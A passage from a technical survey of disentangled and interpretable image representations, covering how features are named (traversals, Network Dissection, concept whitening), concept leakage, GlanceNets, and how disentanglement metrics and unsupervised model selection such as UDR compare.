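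A decoder then reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the whole picture from the parts, their locations and their attributes. A linear classifier trained on the reconstruction reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% on the original summary. Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points.

Because all categories share the same dictionary, Pardyl and colleagues could test whether a concept means the same thing on different objects. They took a marked part in one picture and searched all the others for the region with the most similar mix of concepts. That region was the same part 79.7% of the time, slightly more often than with the best comparable method (79.2%). They also asked 120 people to match concepts to one of four regions in a new picture. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ and 60% and 53% of the time for two other methods. Guessing would give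 25%.

Pardyl and colleagues explain a prediction by removing one concept at a time and measuring how far the score of the predicted class falls. In their examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall. But DisParQ takes its features from DINOv2 after the patches have exchanged information, and Aniraj and colleagues found leakage in DINOv2, among other models. A concept that marks only the wheels of a car could therefore carry information about the rest of the car, and removing the concept would remove that information too.

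## Attaching human concepts to features

The features of a trained β-VAE or part-filter network are identified only by numbers, such as feature 7 or filter 212, so people have to name them. Naming can go wrong even when the training went well. People can name features after training by examining what each one does, or fix the names during training by giving the network information about the concepts they want.

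### Reading traversals

The quickest way to name a VAE feature is to look at a latent traversal in which that feature runs from, say, −3 to 3. If only the fringe grows, the feature is named "fringe".

Sweeping a feature is weaker evidence for its label than it looks. Each sweep starts from one image, and the feature may behave differently for another. The β-VAE hue feature, for example, covered a different part of the colour circle for each starting image. The sweep may also pass through codes that the encoder never produces, so the decoder was not trained on them. Sweeping in only one direction can miss half of what the feature does, as with the CelebA feature for moustaches and glasses.

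Even when a traversal is clean, people can describe what changes using different sets of concepts. Zhu and colleagues give the example of colour, which one can describe by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness. Both descriptions are sensible, and training without labels gives a network no information about which one its user has in mind.

Readers also can't tell from published traversals how the networks were selected. Researchers may train many networks and keep those whose traversals look best. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* that such inspection is a form of supervision and that researchers should make it explicit.

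### Matching features to labels

If the images are labelled, features can be named automatically, without a decoder. One computes every feature for every image, correlates each feature with every labelled factor, and names it after the factor it correlates with most strongly.

However, correlation detects only nearly linear relationships. In the dSprites network with two rotation features, one seems to hold the cosine of the angle and the other the sine. As the heart turns from 0° to 360°, the angle has a correlation of −0.78 with its sine and exactly zero with its cosine. The procedure would name the sine feature "rotation" and leave the cosine feature unnamed, although a person needs both to read the angle. Mutual information would detect both relationships.

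A more serious error arises when factors are correlated in the labelled images. Suppose hair length and gender have a correlation of 0.8, and the images are labelled only for gender. A feature that follows hair length exactly then has a correlation of 0.8 with gender, so it is wrongly named "gender". Changing one factor at a time would expose the mistake, but while this is easy with dSprites, it is usually impossible with photographs.

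A concept may also fit a combination of features better than any single one. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, reviews more than thirty methods for finding concepts inside networks. The most common approach is to attach the concept's name to a vector in the code space, for instance by fitting a linear classifier to labelled examples. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) point out in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that the directions of such vectors can be misleading. If all codes lie far from the origin, the vectors to unrelated concepts point almost the same way. For example, the vectors to concepts at (10, 1) and (10, −1) are only 11° apart. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), makes them point in opposite directions.

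### Network Dissection

For convolutional classifiers, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, automated the whole process. They merged several data sets into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts that range from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels are outlines drawn to the pixel. As in the part-interpretability test that Zhang and colleagues adapted from this method, the program marks the region M where a filter's highest 0.5% of responses fall. It compares M with the outline L of each concept:

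IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images with labels of the relevant kind. If a filter's best score exceeds 0.04, the filter counts as a detector and gets the name of the concept with that score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its filters detect.

A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because a filter marks only 0.5% of all locations. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a filter that never marks anything outside it can score no more than 0.1. When the marked region is the same size as the concept, though, the two need to share only about 8% of their area to reach the threshold. Zhou and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

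The names depend on which concepts Broden includes. If Broden lacks a concept that people would recognise, a filter for it gets a low score or the name of the nearest substitute. For example, the program gave the name "crosswalk" to a filter that people described as detecting horizontal lines, and "chequered" to one that they described as detecting windows. Zhou and colleagues asked raters whether each name described most of the image patches that activated a filter. For the top layer of AlexNet, 71% of the votes on the program's names were positive, compared with 91% for names that people wrote. For the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

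A filter that matches a concept well may also not hold everything the network has encoded about it. Chen and colleagues argue that the rest may be spread across other filters, so switching off the "airplane" filter may not remove the network's information about airplanes.

#### Rotating the axes

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether single filters are easier to interpret than random combinations of filters. Earlier work had suggested that the two are equally easy to interpret. If so, rotating a layer's axes would change which concepts the program finds but not how many.

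Researchers took the 256 filters in the top convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and multiplied their outputs by a random rotation matrix. The number of different concepts with a detector fell steadily as the rotation increased, and was 80% lower after the full rotation. When they retrained the later layers of a similar network, accuracy was 51.7% on the rotated features, compared with 51.9% on the original ones.

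Ordinary training had therefore aligned some axes with concepts, although the classification loss did not require this. The alignment is easy to lose. A network trained with batch normalization, a common step that shifts and rescales each feature over a batch of images, had far fewer detectors than one trained without it, at about the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspect that normalization lets the axes rotate more freely during training.

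### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin use that freedom in a module called concept whitening, which replaces one batch normalization layer in a classifier. The module first whitens the features, which means fixing their means and variances and removing all correlations between them. It then rotates the features so that chosen axes respond to chosen concepts.

Write z for the d features that the layer computes, μ for their mean and Σ for their covariance matrix. Whitening computes

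ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

The results have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. N(0, I) has the same mean and covariance, but whitened features need not follow a Gaussian. The condition on W does not determine it completely. For any rotation matrix Q,

(QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW

so QᵀW whitens the features just as well. This is the ambiguity that prevents a standard Gaussian from selecting meaningful axes, and here labelled examples settle it. For each concept j, the user supplies a set of images that show it. If mⱼ is the average whitened code of those images and qⱼ is column j of Q, training looks for the rotation that solves

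maximise Σⱼ qⱼ · mⱼ, subject to QᵀQ = I

Suppose there are two features, and the whitened codes average (1, 1) for pictures of airplanes and (−0.5, 1) for pictures of beds. On the original axes, airplanes activate both features equally. The best rotation turns the axes by 37°, to q₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and q₂ = (−0.6, 0.8).

| Average response | Axis 1 before | Axis 2 before | Axis 1 after | Axis 2 after |
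|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Beds | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

We can now name axis 1 "airplane" and axis 2 "bed". The remaining 0.2 is unavoidable because the axes must be at right angles to each other and the two averages are not.

In a convolutional network, the module treats each position of the feature maps as a separate code. It summarises a map as one number by taking the maximum in each small region and averaging the maxima. Training alternates between 20 batches in which the network learns to classify with Q fixed and one step that moves Q towards the concept examples with everything else fixed. The examples can come from a different data set, so the classifier's own images need no concept labels.

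#### Accuracy and purity

Chen and colleagues inserted the module into networks that already recognised 365 kinds of scene and trained them for one more pass through the data. The concepts came from cropped photographs of 80 everyday objects, three per run. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over runs and over the layers that received the module.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
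|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Naming the features thus barely lowered accuracy, a better trade-off than the part filters gave on single categories. Going from three concepts to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

Chen and colleagues measured purity by how often held-out pictures of the concept score higher on its axis than held-out pictures of other things. This measure is the AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. In the 16th layer of ResNet-18, it was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". Across 14 concepts, the whitened axes were generally purer than concept vectors fitted to ordinary networks and than the best single filter.

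They also measured the cosine similarity between codes of different concepts and divided it by the similarity between codes of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Some drop was expected, because whitening removes correlations by construction. An ordinary network trained with an extra loss for classifying the concepts is a more informative comparison. Its ratio was still 0.85, so labels alone did not separate the concepts.

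Each axis is named after the concept the user chose, which the layer may not be able to represent. In the second layer, the AUC for "airplane" was only 0.818, and the images that activated the axis most strongly showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher there on "airplane" than on "bed", and the order reversed only in deeper layers. Chen and colleagues regard this as a benefit because the axis reveals which simple pattern an early layer uses in place of the concept, but a user who trusted the label would be misled.

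Most of the layer's 512 axes also have no assigned concept, and the objective constrains only those that do. In a network that judged whether skin lesions were malignant, Chen and colleagues measured each axis's importance by shuffling its values across images and recording how much the loss rose. Shuffling the "age under 20" axis made almost no difference, while the "size of at least 10 mm" axis mattered more than most. The most important axis had no assigned concept. The images that activated it suggest that it tracks the lesion's border, which doctors use in diagnosis, but confirming this would require labels that the data set lacks.

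### Training with a few labels

VAEs can be trained with labels too, and a small number is enough. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 52,000 models on four standard data sets, using either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. For dSprites, 100 images are about 0.01% of the data. The labels are used in an extra term in the loss, so the network learns the general structure of the images from the unlabelled ones and the choice of axes from the labelled ones. The impossibility theorem does not apply here because it covers only the case where none of the factors are observed.

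In the version of this term that later work adopted, the label g of each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the loss for the feature z assigned to it is

−g log σ(z) − (1 − g) log(1 − σ(z)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss is smallest when σ(z) = g, where z is the feature and g is its label. A label of 0.5 pulls the feature towards 0, and a label of 0.9 pulls it towards 2.2. This determines which feature gets which name and makes the feature rise steadily with the factor, so a person can read its values in order.

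With as few as 100 labels, adding the term gave better disentanglement than training without labels and then using the same labels to pick the best model. Both ways of using the labels held up well when Locatello and colleagues rounded them to five values, replaced 10% of them at random, or supplied labels for only two factors. They conclude from the model-picking experiments that it is better to label many factors coarsely than a few precisely. The method requires someone who can see the factors in the data and knows in advance which ones to label, which is reasonable for photographs of chairs but less so for measurements that nobody yet understands.

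### Pairs that differ in few factors

Collecting two related inputs is often easier than labelling one. Neighbouring frames of a video, for example, usually differ in only a few respects. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) studies pairs of images in which the second keeps a random subset of the first one's factors and the rest are resampled. Earlier methods required annotations of how the images in a group were related. This paper's method is trained without information about which factors changed or how many, and the paper proves that the factors are still identifiable under fairly weak assumptions.

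Pairs of images make it possible to distinguish a disentangled code from a rotated one, even when the factors are Gaussian and single images are not enough. Suppose two images differ only in the first of two factors, by 1. In a disentangled code, the features change by (1, 0). In the same code rotated by 45°, they change by (0.71, 0.71). A training method that favours codes in which few features change can therefore select the disentangled code.

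The experiments covered five data sets, including one of images of a real robot arm. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) describes how the program made each pair by drawing new values for either one factor or several, up to all but one. In these pairs, every factor sometimes changes without the others. If two factors always changed together, no number of pairs would separate them. The pairs yield separate features but no names for them, so someone must still match the features to concepts.

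Knowing which factor changed is not always enough either. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) examines labels that identify which attribute changed but not by how much, and concludes that nothing generally guarantees that a model will disentangle all factors. If every pair of images shows one car from two angles, for example, nothing in the data connects the angles of different cars, so a feature could measure each car's angle from a different zero point. It would look like a perfect angle feature for any one car, but the same value would mean different angles for a van and a taxi.

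### Contexts and actions

The iVAE, a 2020 variant of the VAE, requires additional information with each input, such as the time or place of a recording. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) attribute the iVAE's identifiability to replacing the VAE's fixed Gaussian with one that depends on this information.

Two contexts are enough to illustrate the principle. Suppose two independent factors have variances 4 and 1 in the first context and 1 and 4 in the second. Rotating the code by 45° produces two features with a correlation of 0.6 in the first context and −0.6 in the second. Pooled over equal numbers of inputs from both contexts, the correlation is zero, so without the context it would not show that the code was entangled. The method requires the distribution of the factors to change between contexts, and in different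 proportions for different factors.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues instead use actions to separate features. In the physics experiments they have in mind, an action does not change an object's properties but affects which of them can be observed. For example, the gravitational force on a resting object depends on its mass, and the force from a known electric field depends on its charge. They prove that in the most economical representations, where each action uses only the features needed to predict its outcome, the features that a set of actions share are separate from all the others.

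If the gravitational and electric experiments can be run both separately and together, every such representation separates mass (m) from charge (q). If the electric experiment can be run only together with the gravitational one, only mass is guaranteed to be represented on its own, because a code that stores m and m + q would predict every result as well as one that stores m and q.

Their network has two encoders. One computes the means of the features from the observation, and the other computes their variances from the action. Since the KL term penalizes low variance, the second encoder learns to give a high variance to every feature that the action doesn't need, which hides that feature's value in noise.

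In a simulated test, objects either collided with a heavy test mass or moved through an electric field, and the network had to predict their paths. One feature followed the mass, m. The other followed the charge-to-mass ratio, q/m, and not the charge, q, because the path in an electric field depends only on that ratio. The ratio is a real physical quantity, but someone who expected charge and named the feature "charge" would be wrong. Two particles with charge 2 and masses 1 and 4 would get the values 2 and 0.5. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues added an uncontrolled magnetic field strong enough to make both paths depend on both properties, the two features became mixtures of mass and charge. The method therefore requires a record of every action, actions that depend on different properties, and no outside influence strong enough to remove that difference.

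### When a name transfers

Marconato and colleagues use a game to explain what makes a feature's name correct. A person has one knob for each concept and a display of the network's features. The person turns the "size" knob and watches the display. If one feature responds in a way the person can follow, the person may name it "size". The name transfers successfully if it means the same thing when the person uses it to describe the picture as when they use it to describe the feature.

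In symbols, each feature that is supposed to have a name must satisfy

feature j = μⱼ(concept π(j), noise)

where π assigns one concept to each feature. Other concepts do not appear on the right side, so forcing them to change while this one stays fixed must leave the feature alone. Marconato and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to disentanglement. They call a representation aligned if, in addition, each μⱼ on average rises or falls steadily, the requirement that ruled out the jumbled size feature.

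Alignment allows more than one feature to represent the same concept. For example, a network may store a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and both features can be named "temperature". However, a feature cannot mix a known concept with something the person has no word for. The mass-and-charge network fails the test for a person whose concepts are mass m and charge q, because changing either one changes the second feature, but it passes for a physicist whose concepts are m and q/m.

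User studies are needed to test whether a person can follow the response. The definition is still useful in practice because it shows what ordinary checks don't test. A high correlation or AUC shows that a feature responds to its concept, but not that it responds only to that concept.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a feature carries information beyond the concept it is named for. In one test with handwritten digits, researchers train a network on only 4s and 5s, with complete labels, so that one feature stands for "4" and the other for "5". They then use just these two features to classify all the other digits as even or odd. A simple classifier does clearly better than chance, even though neither feature should help.

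Marconato and colleagues define the amount of leakage by comparing two predictors of such a label y. One sees the named features, and the other sees nothing and can only use how common each answer is:

Λ = max E[log q(y | features)] − max E[log r(y)]

If even and odd are equally common, the uninformed predictor has an average log probability of −0.69. If the best predictor using the named features averaged −0.50, the leakage would be 0.19 nats. Marconato and colleagues prove that Λ is zero if the features contain no information about the unnamed factors that determine y, so an aligned representation cannot leak.

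Researchers disagree about the causes. Some blame the use of continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts. A "fur" feature that should be 1 for every cat and dog might be 0.97 for cats and 0.93 for dogs, and a classifier could then use the difference to tell the animals apart. Marconato and colleagues reply that continuous values only make it possible for a feature to carry this extra information. They attribute the problem to training that has not separated the named concepts from everything else.

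Adding labels for the named concepts does not solve the problem and may make it worse. In the digit test, being a 4 or a 5 is statistically related to being any other digit, so the more closely the two features match their concepts, the more information they carry about the digits that training left out.

### GlanceNets

To prevent leakage, *GlanceNets* by Marconato, Passerini and Teso combines a β-VAE with concept labels and a test for unfamiliar inputs. The classifier may use only the named features, which have labels. The other features only help the decoder reconstruct the image. The KL term compares each posterior with a Gaussian for the image's class instead of a single standard Gaussian, so each class forms its own cluster around a central point.

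The network can use these clouds to detect unfamiliar images. It rejects an input if the input's code lies too far from every class centre or if the decoder reconstructs the input too poorly. Marconato and colleagues set both limits so that 95% of the training images pass.

Like GlanceNets, concept bottleneck models predict from labelled concepts, but they have no decoder and no rejection test. GlanceNets were better aligned than these models in 13 of 15 comparisons on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, and about as accurate in 14. The comparisons used concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets' advantage in alignment was as large as 15 percentage points on dSprites. Both kinds of model did poorly on CelebA when only 1% of the training images had labels.

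Two tests measured leakage. The first was the even-or-odd task. In the second, the models learned shape, size and rotation from sprites near the centre of the picture, and then had to tell from these features whether a sprite was close to one corner. Leakage here means 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect score.

| Model | Even or odd | Sprite position |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
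| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

A leakage of 98% corresponds to 99% accuracy at locating the sprite from features that should contain no information about its position. Position hardly varied during training, so the encoder never learned to ignore it.

The middle row of the table also shows that the improvement comes from rejection. Without it, GlanceNets leaked at least as much as their rivals, so better alignment on familiar images did not help. With it, the network rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and Marconato and colleagues gave each rejected image a random label. That alone would cut a leakage of 30% to about 4.5%, if the accepted images leaked as much as the rest. Rejection therefore usefully keeps people from applying leaky features to unfamiliar inputs, but the features still leak. It does not help when a feature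 leaks on familiar images, as in the example of cats and dogs, and it also rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

### Concepts that go together

Many of these methods try to give each concept a feature that is independent of the rest. But Schwalbe notes that the factors people perceive are often dependent, and Chen and colleagues concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky".

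Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.6 across the images, and the network must represent them with two uncorrelated features. If both features match their concepts equally well, each can have a correlation of at most 0.95 with its own concept, and it then has a correlation of 0.32 with the other. For concepts with a correlation of 0.9, these correlations are 0.85 and 0.53. The "airplane" feature would then depend substantially on sky, positively or negatively, and would fail the knob test because the training method requires uncorrelated features.

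Chen and colleagues suggest a remedy that they did not test. Related concepts would share a block of axes instead of each having its own axis, and features could be correlated only with others in the same block.

Marconato and colleagues reply, more fundamentally, that alignment does not require independence. As with hair length and gender, two correlated features can represent airplanes and sky faithfully, as long as painting the sky out of an image leaves the "airplane" feature unchanged.

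The reply also covers concepts that cause one another. Heating metal changes its colour, so a change in temperature should change both the "temperature" and "colour" features, while painting the metal should change only "colour". A representation in which heating left the colour feature unchanged would be wrong, even if its features were independent. Marconato and colleagues also allow mixing within a group of concepts that people naturally combine. For example, two features that encode a position as a distance and an angle can share the name "position", but a blend of nose shape and sky colour has no sensible name.

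## Measuring disentanglement and choosing a model

A feature can have a sensible name and still follow several factors. Researchers therefore also score a whole code for how well it separates the factors. The scores below all compare features with known generative factors, so most published results are for artificial images such as dSprites. (Part filters have their own tests, such as part interpretability.)

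### The β-VAE metric

Higgins and colleagues found no general way to quantify disentanglement, so they devised one. It relies on the idea that if two images show sprites of the same size but differ at random in everything else, a disentangled model's feature for size should hardly change between them, while its other features should change a lot.

1. Choose one factor at random, say size.
2. Generate two images with the same size and random values for all other factors.
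3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their posterior means, feature by feature.
4. Repeat this for a batch of pairs and average the differences. A code with ten features gives ten numbers.
5. Train a linear classifier to predict from these numbers which factor stayed the same. Its accuracy on new batches is the score.

A feature that follows N(0, 1) differs by 1.13 on average between two random images. In a well-disentangled code, a batch where size is the fixed factor would give an average difference near 0 for the size feature and near 1.13 for the other informative features. The classifier is linear so that it can't do the disentangling itself.

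The table shows the scores on dSprites. The classifier had to choose among four factors (the two positions, size and rotation), so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Representation | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| The true factors themselves | 100 |
| DC-IGN | 99.3 |
| β-VAE with β = 4 | 99.23 |
| PCA, first ten components | 84.9 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58 |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 |
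| Untrained VAE | 44.14 |
| Independent component analysis | 42.03 |

DC-IGN is an earlier network that needs some labels. InfoGAN needs none, and trains an image generator so that the code behind each image can be recovered from the image. The β-VAE matched a method that uses labels and beat the ordinary VAE by almost 38 points.

This β-VAE's near-perfect score comes from a test that left out shape, the one factor for which it had no feature, and did not penalise the use of two features for rotation. Higgins and colleagues also trained ten networks per model, scored each three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude a few runs in which training had failed. The table therefore shows how well the better runs did rather than what a single run would probably score.

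### Why PCA does so well

PCA's 84.9% is surprising, because Higgins and colleagues had warned that principal components need not match the factors. PCA scored this high partly because it captures position very well. In a separate test, Higgins and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the value of each factor from the code. It picked the right horizontal position out of 32 in 60.7% of cases with PCA and 52.3% with the β-VAE. For rotation, which has 40 possible values, it was right in 6.0% of cases with PCA and 20.4% with the β-VAE. Holding a position constant therefore probably changes the PCA code in a recognisable way. If the metric's classifier always recognised the two position factors, it would need to be right only about 70% of the time on size and rotation to reach 84.9%.

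The metric itself also contributes, because it does not require one feature per factor. The classifier receives all the features at once and needs only a different pattern of differences for each factor. Take two factors a and b that follow N(0, I), and rotate the code by 20°:

- feature 1 = 0.94a + 0.34b
- feature 2 = −0.34a + 0.94b

The average differences are 0.39 and 1.06 when a stays the same, and 1.06 and 0.39 when b does. A linear classifier can separate these patterns almost perfectly, so the code scores close to 100% even though both features are mixtures. The score drops only near 45°, where the two patterns coincide.

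A code could also score 100% with clean features for only three of the four factors. When the fourth factor is held constant, none of the differences in those three features is small, so the classifier can identify the fourth by elimination.

### Votes, information and importance

Kim and Mnih changed the test to deal with this in their FactorVAE score. They again hold one factor constant over a batch of images, but they look only at which feature varies least. They first divide each feature's variance in the batch by its variance over the whole data set. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) explains that this makes the choice independent of a feature's scale. Each batch gives one vote linking the feature that varies least to the constant factor. A majority vote then assigns every feature to one factor, and the score is the share of new batches for which this assignment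 is right.

A factor without a feature of its own now lowers the score, because the feature that varies least in batches where that factor is constant belongs to another factor. But the 20° code still gets a perfect score. When a is constant, the variances are 0.12 and 0.88, so the metric selects feature 1 every time.

The mutual information gap, or MIG, comes from Chen, Li and colleagues, who also proposed the β-TCVAE. For each factor v, one calculates how much information every feature carries about it and takes the difference between the best feature and the second best:

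MIG = average over factors of [I(best feature; v) − I(second-best feature; v)] / H(v)

Here I is mutual information and H(v) is the entropy of the factor, which is the most information any feature can share with it. The horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. If the most informative feature shares 2.0 nats with position and the second shares 0.4, the gap for this factor is (2.0 − 0.4)/3.47 = 0.46. If the top two features each share 2.0 nats, the gap is 0, however much information the whole code contains about position.

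DCI disentanglement, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, starts from a prediction task. In the version that Locatello and colleagues use, a set of decision trees learns to predict each factor from all the features, and the trained trees show how important every feature was for every factor. For feature j, let pⱼ be its importances for the K factors, rescaled to add up to 1. Its score is

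Dⱼ = 1 − H(pⱼ)/ln K

Suppose there are three factors and a feature has importances 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.64 nats out of a possible 1.10, so the feature scores 0.42 for disentanglement. It would score 1 if it mattered for only one factor, and 0 if it mattered equally for all three. The score for the whole code is an average of the feature scores that gives more weight to important features. The disentanglement, completeness and informativeness framework also has two other scores. Completeness is high when each factor depends on few features, and informativeness measures how well the code predicts the factors.

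MIG and DCI disentanglement correspond to the two versions of the definition of disentanglement. MIG is high when each factor has one feature, and DCI disentanglement is high when each feature has one factor. The β-VAE with a cosine and a sine feature for rotation would have a gap near 0 for rotation, but this would not lower its DCI disentanglement. Conversely, a single feature that stored both coordinates of the sprite could have a large gap for each coordinate but would have low DCI disentanglement. The 20° code, which scores close to the maximum on both the β-VAE metric and the FactorVAE score, has a DCI disentanglement of only 0.48 with squared weights as importances.

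The metrics also differ in the data they need. The β-VAE metric and the FactorVAE score need new images in which one factor stays fixed and the rest vary, which usually requires the program that generated the images. MIG and DCI need only a large labelled sample.

### When the scores disagree

Locatello and colleagues compared how six scores rank the same trained models: the β-VAE metric, the FactorVAE score, MIG, DCI disentanglement, the SAP score of Kumar and colleagues, and modularity, which uses mutual information to test whether each feature depends on one factor. All except modularity agreed strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, and mildly on the other data sets. The β-VAE metric and the FactorVAE score agreed especially closely, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

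Scores that generally agree can still be badly wrong about particular models. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, report an average rank correlation of 0.67 between four of these scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They show a β-TCVAE and a β-VAE with almost the same FactorVAE score, 0.774 and 0.751, although the β-VAE's traversals are visibly cleaner. They also object that all such scores treat one list of factors as the right one, so a network loses points if it describes colour in a different but equally sensible way from the data set.

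Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on codes they constructed by formula. Since no network was involved, any error came from the score itself. Besides DCI disentanglement, they examined the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is common in work on identifiability. MCC pairs each factor with a different feature and averages the correlations of the best pairing.

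MCC fails when the factors are correlated. As the correlation approaches 1, the factors become nearly the same variable, so almost any mixture of them correlates strongly with each one. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of an entangled code then tends to 1. By contrast, DCI disentanglement falls to almost zero for such codes, even though they have lost no information about the factors, so an evaluator could mistake them for codes that contain nothing useful.

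Having more features than factors also distorts the scores. For a code that mixes the factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was just as entangled. Spreading each factor over several features, such as a sine and a cosine, left DCI disentanglement near 1 but lowered MCC from about 0.85 with two features per factor to 0.65 with ten.

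A third problem is that small samples can inflate MCC. With half as many features as samples, and as many features as factors, pure noise scored 0.83, because among many random features some will match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random code's score next to the trained code's. They consider MCC unreliable when there is more than one feature per ten samples, a limit that 64 features and 500 labelled images already exceed.

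R², the share of each factor's variance that a fitted predictor recovers from the code, was the most robust score. Correlated factors and random codes had little effect on it. But with a linear predictor, R² is the same for a disentangled code and for any rotation of it, so it can't show whether individual features are readable.

### The study of 12,000 models

Most papers that introduced a method also reported that it beat the earlier ones. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training all the main methods under the same conditions:

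- six methods, namely the β-VAE, the version with gradually rising capacity, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE;
- seven data sets, namely dSprites, three variants of it with coloured sprites, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds from Munch's *The Scream*, and three sets of pictures of cars, toys and simple 3D scenes;
- six strengths for each method's penalty, such as β from 1 to 16;
- 50 random seeds for every combination.

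That makes 12,600 models, which took about two and a half years of computing time on a single graphics processor. All had ten features and the same network architecture.

No method was consistently the best. On the pictures of cars, the FactorVAE scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and models with a bad strength but a good seed often scored higher than models with a good strength but a bad seed. Locatello and colleagues fitted regressions that predict a model's score from its training set-up. On average, the choice of objective alone explained 37% of the variance, and objective and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

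These shares depend partly on the study's design, because Locatello and colleagues fixed the strengths in advance, and a wider range would probably have given strength a larger share. The seed's share is harder to attribute to the design. A person who trains one network with a method and strength that work well on average may still get an entangled code.

#### Correlated means

During training, the penalties that push codes towards the Gaussian target act on codes sampled from the posteriors, but people who use the features normally read the posterior means. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, as intended, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was the first version of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between the means.

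One way this could happen is that noise hides a correlation between the means, which are the numbers people inspect. Suppose the means of two features each have a variance of 0.01 and their correlation is 0.9. Posterior noise with a variance of 0.99 reduces the correlation of the samples to 0.009, so the aggregate posterior is almost exactly N(0, I). By the formula for Gaussians, the total correlation of the samples is close to zero, while that of the means is 0.83 nats.

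#### Can good settings be transferred?

All the scores require labels, so Locatello and colleagues looked for ways to choose a model without them. Quantities that can be calculated from unlabelled data, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, had no clear relation to disentanglement. No single regularisation strength worked well in every setting.

To test whether settings transfer, they then chose the method and strength that scored highest on one data set with one seed, trained a model with another seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the transferred setting did at least as well over 10,000 trials.

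| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The transferred setting was clearly useful only when the data and the score stayed the same, and in that case one would already need labels. The 54.9% success rate is close to chance and slightly inflated because ties count as successes. Transfer did work between dSprites and its coloured variant. But even with a good setting, one still can't tell which of its 50 seeds turned out well.

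Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their study used mostly synthetic images with independent factors, a single type of network, and a fixed number of features. Its negative results therefore apply most strongly to the VAEs and benchmarks of 2018.

### Choosing a model without labels

The quantities that failed in that study each describe a single network. Duan and colleagues instead compare networks trained with different seeds. Their premise is that disentangled representations resemble each other, while entangled ones differ from network to network. If the networks have found the same features, those features are probably disentangled.

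The argument rests on work by Rolínek and colleagues. If a VAE's diagonal noise favours particular axes for a data set, successful runs should all end up on those axes, apart from the order and sign of the features. Failed runs should differ by at least a rotation. The evidence that failed runs differ in this way is weaker. Duan and colleagues rely mainly on experiments in which networks trained on the same task developed different internal representations.

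Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps.

1. Train networks with several settings and many seeds per setting.
2. Pair each network with others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure the similarity of every feature in one network to every feature in the other, over the same images. Ignore signs, and leave out silent features, defined as those with a KL term below 0.01 nats.
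4. Score how close the resulting table is to a one-to-one match. A network's final score is the median over its pairs.

For each row and column of the table, step 4 divides the square of the largest entry by the sum of the entries. The pair's score is the average of these values. If two networks have learned the same two features in opposite order, every row and column contains a 1 and a 0, and the score is 1. If one of the codes is then rotated by 45°, all four similarities are about 0.71. Each row and column gives 0.5/1.41, and the score falls to 0.35.

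Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, most of them from the study by Locatello and colleagues. UDR's rank correlation with the labelled scores averaged 0.54, or 0.60 when they compared networks across all settings, which is only a little below the 0.67 among the labelled scores themselves. But the correlation with MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81 depending on the method, the data set and the version of UDR. Five comparisons per network were enough for a usable ranking on dSprites.

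UDR can go wrong in several ways.

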